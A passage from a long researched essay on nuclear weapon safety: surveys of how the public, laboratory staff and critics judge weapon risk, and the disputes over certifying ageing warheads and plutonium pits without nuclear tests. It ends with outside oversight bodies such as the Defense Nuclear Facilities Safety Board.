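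"Laboratory staff" is also a misleading label for people who know about weapons. Two of the four laboratories that took part, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Berkeley, did not normally do weapons research. Five others declined, including Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues combined the answers from all four laboratories, so readers cannot compare a Sandia engineer who had tested burned switches with a Berkeley physicist who had never seen a bomb. That comparison would be a much better test of whether inside knowledge reassures people.

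"More complete information" might not reassure the public. Its effect depends on whether people learn about the strong links or about the Goldsboro accident. The researchers thanked Stan Spray, who gave Sandia's Burned-Board Briefing, for his help with the survey. He knew far more than most people about how safety devices worked, and what he knew worried him.

Still, some laboratory staff had good reason to be reassured by 1993, because the cuts President Bush announced in 1991 had dealt with many of the weapons that worried engineers most. A Sandia employee who knew this could reasonably have rated the danger lower than someone who remembered only the newspaper stories of 1990. Knowledge may explain part of the gap, though the survey could not measure how much.

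### Trust and perceived risk

The survey has better evidence about trust. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted various sources to give reliable information about nuclear weapons. The public put university scientists first and groups critical of nuclear weapons second, and it trusted Congress least. Laboratory staff put their own colleagues first and the news media last. None of the three groups had much confidence that the government had told the truth about pollution from weapons factories. Even the laboratory staff, on average, rated the government's accuracy below the middle of the scale.

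The researchers then compared trust with the risk index. They combined trust in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and laboratory scientists into one score, and trust in critical groups and the media into another. In all three groups, people who trusted the government and its laboratories saw less risk, and people who trusted the critics and the media saw more. For the two groups of scientists, the fitted lines were:

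UCS members: risk index = 6.5 − 0.51 × trust in government and laboratories + 0.15 × trust in critics and media

Laboratory staff: risk index = 3.9 − 0.31 × trust in government and laboratories + 0.31 × trust in critics and media

In the survey, the gap between UCS members and laboratory employees on the risk index was 2.9 points. If a UCS member and a laboratory employee had both rated their trust in every source at 5 out of 10, their expected scores would be 4.7 and 3.9, a gap of 0.8. The gap would be 1.9 if both had rated every source at 2, so the calculation is rough. Still, differences in trust, unlike differences in claimed knowledge, are associated with a large part of the disagreement between the two groups of scientists.

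This does not prove that distrust made the UCS members see more risk. Someone who concludes that nuclear weapons are dangerous has good reason to distrust officials who call them safe. Both opinions could also come from a person's politics or a career spent on one side of the argument. The survey also does not show whether the trust was deserved. A laboratory employee may trust colleagues because he has watched them find and fix faults, or because he likes them and the laboratory pays his salary.

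Trust accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in the public's answers, compared with 21 percent for UCS members and 24 percent for laboratory staff. Most of the public had probably never had reason to decide how far to trust the Energy Department on nuclear weapons, so their answers may have been fairly casual.

### The later surveys

The university researchers repeated the survey in 1995 with the public alone. The public's average rating for unauthorised use rose from 4.1 to 4.7, then fell to 3.9 in 1997. For the 1997 survey, Herron and Jenkins-Smith replaced the UCS members and laboratory staff with state legislators and with scientists from a general directory, *American Men and Women of Science*.

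Those scientists gave unauthorised use an average rating of 2.1 and the legislators gave it 2.3, both close to the laboratory staff's 1.9 in 1993. In 1997 all three groups thought an accidental nuclear detonation slightly more likely than unauthorised use, and the public again saw more danger than the other two.

These results weaken the idea that laboratory staff were calm only because of their employer. Most scientists in a general directory don't work at the laboratories, although 59 percent of those who replied had dealt professionally with staff at an Energy Department laboratory. The results equally weaken the idea that technical knowledge makes people calm. State legislators are seldom weapons experts, and the scientists thought they knew no more about national security than the public did. Perhaps people with successful careers in established institutions tend to trust other established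 institutions. The survey method may also have affected the results, because the public answered by telephone while the scientists and legislators filled in a form.

The researchers also found that earlier questions could unintentionally change people's answers to later ones. In 1995, people rated the risks of driving a car and owning a gun just before rating the risks of managing nuclear weapons. In 1997, they instead answered questions about international security and nuclear war first. The nuclear ratings fell sharply between the two surveys, so the researchers tested both versions on people in Albuquerque in February 1998. Asking first about cars and guns raised the nuclear ratings by 0.9 to 1.3 points. People may have been judging nuclear weapons against whatever they had just been asked about.

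Herron and Jenkins-Smith corrected the 1995 figures for the effect of question order and still found a modest fall in most of the ratings by 1997. They did not correct the 1993 figures, although people that year had just rated pesticides, nuclear power plants and contaminated blood. Their finding that the public became less worried between 1993 and 1997 is therefore doubtful. Question order alone cannot explain the 1993 gap between the public and the laboratory staff, which was about three points.

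A broader question in the later surveys gives a longer view. People had to choose between two statements about the American arsenal. According to one, it deterred attacks and its benefits far outweighed its risks. According to the other, it threatened civilisation, "cannot be safely managed", and its risks far outweighed its benefits. Herron, Jenkins-Smith and Silva (2012), in *US Public Perspectives on Security*, give the share who chose the second statement:

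| Year | Method | Chose "cannot be safely managed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Telephone | 27% |
| 2001 | Telephone | 21% |
| 2010 | Internet | 27% |
| 2011 | Internet | 23% |

These figures barely changed in twelve years, but they are weak evidence of what people believed about safety. Each statement combines several claims, and neither fits the view that the weapons are useful but badly looked after. Many people probably answered according to whether they wanted the country to have nuclear weapons.

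In 2011 the researchers also asked whether experts from different organisations could be trusted to describe the risks of used nuclear fuel. People highly trusted experts from the national laboratories but expected them to play down the risks, and expected the Environmental Protection Agency to exaggerate them. The question was about waste, but the answers suggest that people can think experts competent without thinking them entirely frank. The 1993 questions did not capture this distinction.

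By then Sandia was sharing the cost with the University of Oklahoma, where the researchers had moved, and Sandia Lab News reported that the laboratory used the results to inform its work. A weapons laboratory has an interest in how such findings are presented, and Sandia Lab News' *Survey shows public concerned over national security, still supports nuclear arsenal* (2000) emphasised support for nuclear weapons when it reported the 1999 results. But the sponsorship did not stop the researchers from publishing unflattering findings, such as the public's low trust in government information. The bigger problem is that the public record depends heavily on one sponsor's questions.

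In December 2015 Shawn Burns of Sandia presented a plan to continue the series, arguing that a government laboratory could supply "rigorous objective data" to a debate between supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence (Burns 2015, *Nuclear Security Survey*). Nobody appears to have published a later survey in the series that covers nuclear weapon safety. There also appears to be no published national poll from 2024 to 2026 that asks Americans how likely an accidental nuclear detonation is, or whether they trust the people who tell them it is unlikely. Recent polls measure fear of nuclear war, but a person can fear a war and still think the weapons are safe in storage. The best figures on public beliefs about nuclear weapon accidents are therefore almost thirty years old, and the only figures for laboratory staff are older.

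### The certainty trough

Sandia's survey treated the laboratories as a single group of insiders. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that insiders differ from one another in a predictable way. He thought it too simple to expect those closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know nothing about it to fear it.

MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is a history of ballistic missile guidance systems. Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by the radius of a circle in which half its warheads should land. They estimate this radius by combining test flights with calculations of the errors in the missile's instruments. But the United States tested its land-based missiles by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands, while in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, so using the tests to predict wartime accuracy required arguing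 that the two flights were similar enough.

The engineers who produced the figure knew how many such judgements had gone into it. Military planners received the finished number and had little reason to question it. Supporters of rival weapons, such as bombers, and people who distrusted the whole enterprise had strong reasons to look for flaws. MacKenzie drew this pattern as a curve of uncertainty, which is moderate among a technology's makers, drops to a trough among its committed users, and is highest among people alienated from it.

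His evidence comes mainly from history and interviews. He did not measure certainty on a scale for a random sample of each group, so the curve shows a rough pattern and cannot predict how much certainty will differ between groups. The curve is also hard to test, because a researcher who already knows that somebody is confident may be tempted to classify that person as a user.

MacKenzie's curve fits only part of the Sandia survey. The UCS members were alienated from the weapons programme and saw a lot of risk, as he would expect. But the researchers did not survey the most obvious committed users, such as bomber crews, generals and Pentagon officials, and they did not separate the laboratory staff who made weapons from those who merely worked for the same department. If anything, the laboratory results go against MacKenzie, since staff who claimed more knowledge of nuclear technology saw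 less risk. The researchers also asked about risk, whereas MacKenzie wrote about certainty. An engineer can think that an accident is very unlikely and still admit that his estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

MacKenzie's idea is more helpful in explaining the long dispute over the W69 and other old weapons. Peurifoy, Stevens and Spray knew how the switches failed and doubted the weapons were safe enough. The officials and officers who relied on the weapons, such as Cheney and General Power, were more confident.

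Closeness to the weapons does not fully explain who doubted their safety. Cook and Narath, who opposed refitting the old bombs, were Sandia insiders too. The record is also biased, because the engineers who worried wrote letters and histories, while those who were satisfied had less reason to write. We know that some of the makers were more doubtful than the users, but not whether most were.

### How insiders become confident

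If people who work with nuclear weapons are often confident in them, they may have gained that confidence before or after taking the job. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found evidence that much of this confidence came afterwards. He did fieldwork in the late 1980s among scientists at Livermore, the laboratory that later declined to take part in the survey. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he describes recruits whose political views varied widely and included liberal ones. At work they learned to keep secrets, to see deterrence as a way of preventing war, and to trust their colleagues' judgement.

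Nuclear tests were central to this education. A young designer proposed an idea, defended it before senior colleagues and then waited to see whether the explosion under the Nevada desert matched the prediction. A good result raised both the designer's standing and everyone's confidence in the weapon. Gusterson compared the tests to rituals that give people a sense of control over something frightening.

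Comparing tests to rituals can sound dismissive, but a test provides better evidence than most rituals because its predictions can fail. Most tests, however, did not measure safety. A bomb that explodes on command as predicted shows that its designers understand how it works, but not what it will do in a burning aircraft. Scientists who had earned their confidence about how bombs work could easily extend it to safety without noticing.

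The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas describes a similar mistake among leaders and scholars. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argues that they are overconfident about their ability to control nuclear crises, partly because they take a crisis that ended well as evidence of good management. He has also criticised French secrecy for making such beliefs hard to correct. Since 2008, French law has permanently closed public archives that could help someone design, make, use or locate a nuclear weapon. Officials can interpret this rule broadly, and people who can't see records of past mistakes have little reason to doubt that the system works.

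Pelopidas's research group at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, refuses money from both organisations with a stake in nuclear weapons and campaigners against them, to avoid sponsorship bias. His work is therefore more independent than a survey paid for by Sandia, though his conclusions could still be wrong. His argument is mainly about crises between countries, so it applies only indirectly to bombs in storage or on aircraft. A critic can show that someone claimed more than the evidence supported at the time, as Cheney did about the W88, but cannot check that person's estimate against the true chance of a nuclear accident, which nobody knows.

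### Which differences come from knowledge?

Knowledge clearly made a difference with the nuclear artillery shells. The experts who changed their minds after the three-dimensional calculations still worked for the same laboratories and presumably trusted their colleagues as much as before.

The gap between the UCS members and the laboratory staff seems to reflect a difference in trust, or in the politics and experience that shape trust, more than a difference in knowledge. The two groups had similar scientific training and did about equally well on the factual test, and most of the gap disappears among people with moderate trust in every source. But some laboratory staff had access to secret information that the UCS members lacked, and the survey could not measure its effect.

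The two causes of the difference between the public and the laboratory staff cannot be separated. The researchers did not ask the public how much they knew about nuclear technology, and the public's trust in different sources explained little of how they rated the risks. The groups also differed in education, politics, employment and the way they answered the questions.

A better test would give randomly chosen people different facts and compare their answers. One group could read about strong and weak links, another about the single switch that worked at Goldsboro, and a third about both. If the full account made people more worried but also more willing to believe the laboratory that provided it, that would be a strong argument for telling the public more. The published Sandia surveys have never tested in this way whether better information lowers perceived risk, and it may do so only when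 the information is reassuring.

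## How confidence in reliability is kept up without nuclear tests

The designers Gusterson met at Livermore learned to trust their weapons by exploding them in tests. The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992. Since then, the laboratories have inspected the weapons, tested their parts, simulated their explosions and studied the records of old tests to judge whether each weapon would still work. Outsiders can see little of this evidence, so when experts have disagreed about it, as they did over two submarine warheads and the ageing of plutonium, the public has mostly had to decide which experts to believe.

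### What nuclear tests could show

Even when the laboratories could explode weapons, they tested too few of each type to measure reliability by counting failures. Miller and colleagues told Congress in 1987 that a weapon type usually had fewer than ten nuclear tests during its development and service life. Even ten successes in a row would not prove high reliability, because if one weapon in four were a dud, ten chosen at random would still all work about 6 percent of the time.

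The tests mainly showed whether designers understood what they were doing. Nobody had to know how a forty-year-old warhead would behave, because the military replaced weapons before they grew old. The anthropologist Laura McNamara notes in *Representing Time* (2002) that the average age of the stockpile never exceeded 15 years.

Nuclear tests uncovered serious faults. According to Miller and colleagues, about a third of the designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve a problem, and in three-quarters of those cases testing had also revealed the problem. The W45, a warhead for small missiles, gave only half its expected yield when Livermore tested it in an aged condition. The W80, a cruise missile warhead, was about to enter service when Los Alamos tested one at the lowest temperature it might meet. The primary gave a small fraction of its expected yield,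 too little to ignite the secondary. Earlier nuclear tests, cold tests without a nuclear explosion and computer models had shown no sign of the problem. In 1987 the designers still could not reproduce the failure from basic physics.

Miller and colleagues wanted testing to continue, but they reported that engineers had fixed most stockpile problems without it. When parts inside the W58 corroded, for example, designers relied on calculations and on their experience testing a similar fault in another weapon.

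### Inspection, experiments and simulation

Congress suspended testing for nine months in 1992, and successive presidents have continued the moratorium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The Department of Energy had adopted a substitute for testing, called stockpile stewardship, in 1995.

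Technicians start by choosing warheads of each type at random and taking them apart. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2006) notes that a warhead has several thousand non-nuclear components. Engineers can test these fully without a nuclear explosion, and can often test enough of them to estimate their failure rate. They cannot test the primary, the secondary and the case around them this way, so they must combine evidence from several partial methods.

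| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Taking warheads apart | Corrosion, cracks and decaying materials | How much a flaw would reduce the yield |
| Component tests | Whether batteries, fuzes and switches work | The nuclear explosion |
| Hydrodynamic tests | How the high explosive squeezes a mock pit | Fission |
| Subcritical experiments | How real plutonium responds to explosive shock, without a self-sustaining chain reaction | Boosting and the secondary |
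| Laser and electrical-pulse experiments | How materials behave at extreme temperatures and pressures | The whole weapon |
| Computer simulation | How a flaw might affect the whole explosion | Anything missing from the model |

Designers check their simulations against data from the old underground tests. Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer began work in 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *Draft Pit Production PEIS Appendix A* (2026), part of an environmental study of its plans to make new pits. Better computers can reveal faults that tests missed, as three-dimensional calculations did with the artillery shells. But the test data become less useful as a weapon ages or engineers change its parts.

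Each year the three laboratories assess every type of weapon. They also certify to the president that the country does not need to resume testing, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Federal law requires each laboratory to have a red team challenge its assessment, much as the Drell panel had recommended.

A senior designer at Los Alamos told McNamara that the annual certification was "a paper exercise". He worried about the experts as much as the weapons. Nuclear tests had once shown which designers knew their job, and he did not see who would certify their replacements. A designer who makes a bad prediction about an old warhead today may never find out, whereas before 1992 a designer could find out within months or years.

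### Margin and uncertainty

The laboratories make their judgements more systematic by comparing each weapon's margin with its uncertainty. A primary, for example, has to release a minimum amount of energy to ignite the secondary. The margin is how far the primary's expected yield lies above that minimum. The uncertainty is how wrong the estimate of the margin could be because of variations in manufacture, gaps in knowledge of the physics or errors in the models.

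The real figures are secret, but an invented example shows how the method works. Suppose that a weapon has a margin of 10 units, and the laboratory knows this to within 4. The ratio is

10 ÷ 4 = 2.5

Even if the estimate is 4 units too high, the weapon works with 6 units to spare. If ageing cuts the margin to 6, the ratio falls to

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

and in the worst case only 2 units remain. Below a ratio of 1, the laboratory can no longer rule out failure. It can improve the ratio by restoring some of the margin, perhaps by replacing the boost gas more often, or by running experiments that reduce the uncertainty.

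A ratio of 2.5 does not translate into a percentage chance that the weapon will work. The ratio is also only as reliable as the estimate of uncertainty. If the laboratory has missed something and the true uncertainty in the example is 12, the ratio is about 0.8 and the weapon may fail. Similarly, before the cold test, the designers of the W80 thought they had good evidence that the warhead would work, but they had missed the effect that made it fail.

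The laboratories themselves set the failure point, using old tests and simulations, and decide how much uncertainty to allow. They know the weapons best, but under this arrangement a weapon's designers set the standard by which they judge it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office urged the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to "refine and more effectively manage" its approach to certification. Outsiders cannot see the failure points or the ratios, because these would reveal how the weapons work. At best they can read a conclusion, without the numbers, from somebody who has seen them.

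### The argument over the W47

In the 1980s the W47, a Polaris missile warhead, became evidence in a debate about banning nuclear tests. Livermore had found that corrosion in the warhead's safing device would have made many W47s duds, and had needed a test to certify the replacement primary. Jack Rosengren described the W47 and other faulty weapons in an unclassified 1983 study, which opponents of a test ban often cited.

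Kidder, a Livermore physicist, examined Rosengren's cases in *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report from the standpoint of a comprehensive test ban*. When Rosengren defended his study, Kidder replied in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* (1987). He argued that the W45, W47 and W52 had entered the stockpile without adequate testing, so their failures were no guide to the reliability of thoroughly tested weapons. Engineers had not needed nuclear tests to find or correct the problems with three others, the W56, W58 and W68.

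The history of the W47 supports him. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the missile was due to enter service in 1963. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Pentagon asked for the first warheads by October 1960. Livermore therefore had to finish the design in a hurry, with no nuclear tests after the moratorium began in 1958.

In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore to let Kidder study the question further. The laboratory's director agreed, but he also had Miller write a report, so Congress received two opposing reports from the same laboratory. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), Kidder concluded that the existing weapons were robust enough for engineers to rebuild them without a nuclear test. He wanted the government to prepare for a test ban by securing the materials needed to rebuild them.

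Miller and colleagues answered that there was "no such thing as a 'thoroughly tested' weapon". Experts had considered each of the faulty designs reliable when it entered the stockpile. Miller and colleagues also doubted that anyone could make exact copies of old warheads, because suppliers close, materials change and factory workers know things that nobody has written down. Livermore had rebuilt the W68, a later submarine warhead, after its explosive began to decompose. When designers tested the rebuilt version, its yield fell further than they had expected, and they could not explain why.

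Kidder had the better case on the W47, because Livermore built it in unusual circumstances. The W68 gives some support to each side, since the rebuilt warhead's yield was still acceptable but its designers had predicted it wrongly. The W80 failed in the cold before it entered service, so it mainly shows that new designs should be tested at every temperature they may meet. The B61 bomb is harder for Kidder to dismiss. Its first version entered service in 1968, and a nuclear test in the early 1980s revealed that the B61 had a milder form of the same weakness.

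The two sides never settled the argument, and Congress stopped the tests five years later, partly for reasons of arms control. Miller and colleagues had warned that weapon scientists' judgement might decline in as little as three to five years. The laboratories have now certified the stockpile for three decades without a test. This counts against the most alarming version of that forecast but does not refute it, because the scientists whose judgement is in doubt are the ones who certify the stockpile.

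### The argument over the W76

A dispute about the W76, then the most numerous warhead in the American arsenal, became public in 2004. *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* (Broad 2005, New York Times) reported that W76s made up about 1,500 of some 5,000 active warheads. Richard Morse, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, believed the W76s would probably fail.

Morse was concerned about the uranium case around the two stages. To save weight, the designers had made it extremely thin, in places not much thicker than a beer can. The case has to hold together for microseconds while radiation from the primary ignites the secondary. Morse had studied how small irregularities in a material can grow into turbulence when it becomes extremely hot. He argued that tiny variations in the case could let this turbulence break it up too early. If that happened, the secondary would not ignite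 and the warhead would explode with much less force than intended.

Morse raised the problem during a review of the warhead in 1996, and says that the organisers soon "disinvited" him. He tried again as the government prepared to refurbish the W76. In March 2004, he and three other current or former Los Alamos scientists put their case to officials at a secret meeting. Everet Beckner, who ran the weapons programme at NNSA, said afterwards that he had "high confidence" in the design. Officials pointed out that the W76 had exploded successfully in Nevada. But Beckner also told Broad that the W76 was "the one we worry about the most".

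The test record is good evidence against Morse's strongest claim, but weaker evidence against a lower failure rate. Five tests in a row would all succeed only about 3 percent of the time if half of all W76s were duds, but 59 percent of the time if one in ten were. Outsiders cannot tell how much the successes prove, because the government has not published how many tests the W76 had or how closely the test devices matched the cases that came off the production line.

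Lewis (2005) observed in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* that Morse's claims made the warhead a perfect excuse for people who wanted to resume testing or design new weapons. This explains why a technical disagreement about a thin metal case became so heated, though it does not make Morse wrong. Many arms-control advocates disliked both possible remedies, fearing that refurbishment would lead to dangerous new designs and that replacement would lead to new tests.

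In 2004 Congress began a programme to develop replacement warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads*, NNSA argued that small changes made during repeated refurbishments would add up and reduce confidence in the old designs. In 2007 officials chose a Livermore design to replace some of the W76s, but Congress refused to pay for it. Two years later NNSA asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, to examine the accumulating changes. In its *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009), JASON found no evidence that these changes had made it riskier to certify the warheads.

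The W76 stayed in service, and its refurbishment gave some support to Miller's warning about copying old weapons. NNSA struggled to make a classified material known as Fogbank. In 2009, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that auditors had criticised the agency's management of the programme. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, replied that the agency had by then solved the Fogbank problem, and that the latest delay involved the arming system, which engineers can replace without a nuclear test. NNSA finished refurbishing the warheads at the end of 2018. It has never published evidence that would let outsiders check Morse's claim about the case.

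### How plutonium ages

The plutonium pits in American warheads now average about 43 years old, and nobody has exploded one anywhere near that age. Plutonium changes with age because it is radioactive. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, about one atom in 30,000 decays each year, so roughly one in 700 has decayed after 43 years. The lost plutonium matters little, but each decaying atom shoots out a helium nucleus and recoils, and both knock nearby atoms out of place. Scientists worried that this damage might make the metal change its crystal structure and crack, or that the helium might collect in bubbles and weaken it.

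Los Alamos and Livermore studied these effects for several years and estimated in 2006 that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). They used data from old nuclear tests, laboratory experiments and simulations. JASON reviewed the work and concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", and that the laboratories knew how to deal with the exceptions.

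This weakened the argument for replacement warheads, but NNSA pointed out that plutonium was not the only part of a warhead that aged, citing explosives, other organic materials and corrosion. Past faults support this point, since corrosion disabled the W47 and decomposing explosive threatened the W68. But those faults do not show that the country needs a factory for new pits.

In 2019 JASON looked at the question again in a short letter to the government. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), the scientists said they had not had enough time for a full study. They still recommended that the country start making pits again "as expeditiously as possible", alongside more research on ageing. That recommendation helped to justify NNSA's existing plan to make 80 pits a year.

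Congress then ordered a full study, which JASON completed in March 2026. The summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin. In the earlier example, that might be when the ratio falls to 1. If the margin had fallen from 10 to 6 over 40 years and kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 4, the size of the uncertainty, after another 20 years. A better experiment that reduced the uncertainty to 3 would add ten years to the estimated lifetime without changing the pit. But the estimate would be wrong if the damage sped up.

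JASON reported that scientists had seen no relevant ageing before 2010 but had since seen some effects, both in pits as old as those in the stockpile and in artificially aged plutonium. The changes were gradual and did "not call into question present weapons performance". JASON expected updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030. It also warned that some statistical analyses of historical data were "difficult, and risky", because the original experiments had not been designed to detect ageing.

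### The redacted summary

The Union of Concerned Scientists requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. In July 2026 NNSA sent the group a completely blacked-out copy, although the document was marked unclassified. In the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing science that did not support its plans. NNSA released the full summary on 7 August but kept the rest of the study secret.

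A notice on the summary's first page limited it to NNSA and its contractors because it concerned "critical technology". But the two pages of conclusions contain no weapon data, and the government had published the summaries of JASON's earlier studies. Withholding the text made people more suspicious of NNSA than its contents would have.

Both sides can quote the summary. In it, JASON recommended "establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with future ageing. NNSA had already argued that many ageing pits would need replacing "in the coming years", in a draft environmental study that Nuclear Watch New Mexico quotes. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, had said in 2021 that nobody could prove the old pits would fail, or that they would work. He proposed removing the doubt by making new ones immediately.

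The critics emphasised the finding that pits were ageing slowly. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding argued that the new pits were really for new warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico thought little had changed since 2006, which goes further than JASON's summary. The summary describes ageing effects that scientists had not seen in 2006 and does not repeat the estimate of 100 years. Some opponents of the factories are more cautious about the science. The Los Alamos Study Group (2023) argued that ageing was not the main reason for making pits, but also that nobody could claim to know they would last a century.

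JASON's advice makes most sense as a case for insurance against pit failure. At 80 pits a year, replacing the pits in a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads would take about 46 years, so a country that waited for clear signs of failure could be too late to replace them in time. This is a good reason to have a working factory, but it does not show that the country needs to make 80 pits a year now.

The money involved gives people on one side a strong interest in how long existing plutonium pits will last. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. NNSA's working estimate for the plant is $25 billion, and it expects to finish the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035. Even the Energy Department had doubts about how the work was going, and its deputy secretary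 ordered an internal review in August 2025. Nuclear Watch New Mexico has sued to see the result. Groups that oppose new warheads have an interest too, because evidence that the old ones will last helps their case.

### Should the United States test again?

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of missiles without warheads. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the plan was for "system tests", not nuclear explosions. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a full nuclear test this century, but in February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret low-yield test in 2020, which China denied. The American moratorium on nuclear test explosions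 was still in force in August 2026, when Nuclear Watch New Mexico warned that new warhead designs might lead the United States to abandon it.

A single test would provide almost no information about how many warheads were duds. Even if only one weapon in 20 worked, a test would have a 5 percent chance of success. But a test could show whether the laboratories' models correctly predict how an old primary behaves, and it would give younger designers the experience that the man McNamara interviewed thought they lacked. The laboratories would also gain money and prestige from a new series of tests, so outsiders would need to scrutinize their opinion that one was necessary. Their annual certifications that no test is needed are more persuasive because they go against that interest, although the laboratories have received large budgets for computers and experiments in return.

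Testing would also help other countries. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China only 45, so China would probably learn more from new tests. Arms-control groups make this argument because they want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it should also persuade anyone who wants to keep the American lead.

The case for nuclear testing is stronger for new designs than for the existing weapons, which designers tested when they were new and which JASON thinks are ageing slowly. The Department of Energy acknowledges that the laboratories need to keep developing ways to certify designs "without extensive test histories". Kidder argued in 1987 that the country could trust weapons it had already tested thoroughly, but his argument applies less the more a new warhead differs from those weapons.

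## Who can check safety claims from outside

Most people cannot judge a safety claim about a nuclear weapon for themselves, but they can ask whether anyone outside the weapons programme has checked it, and on what terms. A useful outside check needs five things:

- access to the people and documents behind the claim, including those the builder would rather not show
- enough technical skill to understand them
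- independence, so that the builder does not choose, pay or dismiss the checker
- the right to publish, at least in outline
- the power to compel an answer

A checker who can compel an answer can make officials explain why they rejected a warning, even if the checker cannot give them orders. Peurifoy lacked the power to compel an answer in 1988, when no one replied to his letter about the W69.

The ratings below are rough judgements, based mainly on the American record.

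| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Right to publish | Power to compel an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared expert panel | Strong, while invited | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Standing safety board | Strong in law | Strong | Strong | Strong, except for secrets | Partial |
| Legislators' auditors | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong, except for secrets | Partial |
| Journalists and campaigners | Weak | Varies | Strong | Strong | Weak |

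Panels depend on the goodwill of the people they examine. The Drell panel saw secret designs because Congress asked and the energy secretary agreed, and JASON had to wait for NNSA to release its 2026 summary.

As Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to see agency records. Its staff are usually better placed to judge management than physics. For example, GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) recommended that the government's nuclear safety board make clear who was responsible for each goal in its staffing plan.

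Journalists can publish quickly, but they have to get the documents first. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that the Energy Department had overhauled its safety directives for new reactors and shared them with the companies it regulates, but not with the public. The department published the rules, which did not cover weapons plants, a month after NPR revealed that they existed.

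### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The standing board has the best ratings in the table, on paper. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after revelations about unsafe work in the weapons factories. The law, reprinted in the DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), provides for five members, no more than three from one party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. They may not work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have significant financial ties to either.

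The board oversees plants, laboratories and waste stores at 11 sites. Its remit excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, naval reactors and the transport of nuclear explosives. So it can examine whether workers might set off a weapon while taking it apart, but not whether the same weapon would be safe in a bomber crash. The dispute over the W69 would have been outside its remit.

The board can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and station inspectors at the sites. It can also require reports from the energy secretary, who is legally bound to provide them. The secretary must answer the board's formal recommendations in writing but may reject them, including because of cost. Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* reports that Nathan Anderson of GAO told the Seattle Times that the board "operates with the power of persuasion". It cannot close a plant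 or stop construction.

The board has sometimes persuaded the department to make changes. In 2010 and 2011 the board's staff confirmed whistleblowers' warnings about a waste treatment plant at Hanford, in Washington state, and the department changed the design. The board had less success at the Savannah River Site, which handles tritium for weapons. In 2019 it made a recommendation about the site's tritium plants, and the department rejected it. The board could not force the department to accept its advice, but in 2023 it required a yearly report on what the department was doing to protect nearby workers from tritium in a severe accident, such as a fire after an earthquake.

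### The first fight over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order limiting what its staff could share with the board. According to ProPublica, the order barred the board from some sensitive information and told officials to speak to it "with one voice". ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018) reported that the order could also have removed 71 percent of the buildings from the board's jurisdiction. These buildings held dangerous materials but posed no risk to the public outside the site. An NNSA official said the board would keep some access to them. Board members objected that the order neglected workers, the explicit subject of half of the board's 41 technical reports.

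Congress sided with the board. In December 2019 it replaced the board's right to "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the secretary assigned to a building (U.S. Code, 2023). The department revised its order in 2020, but GAO found that concerns about the board's access remained, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020). Congress then told the department and the board to write down how they would work together. They signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a more detailed supplement a few months later.

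### One member left

The board lost its quorum of three on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October at the end of his second term. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that his departure left one member, Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027. The board had also fallen below a quorum under President Biden, so neither party has reliably kept the seats filled.

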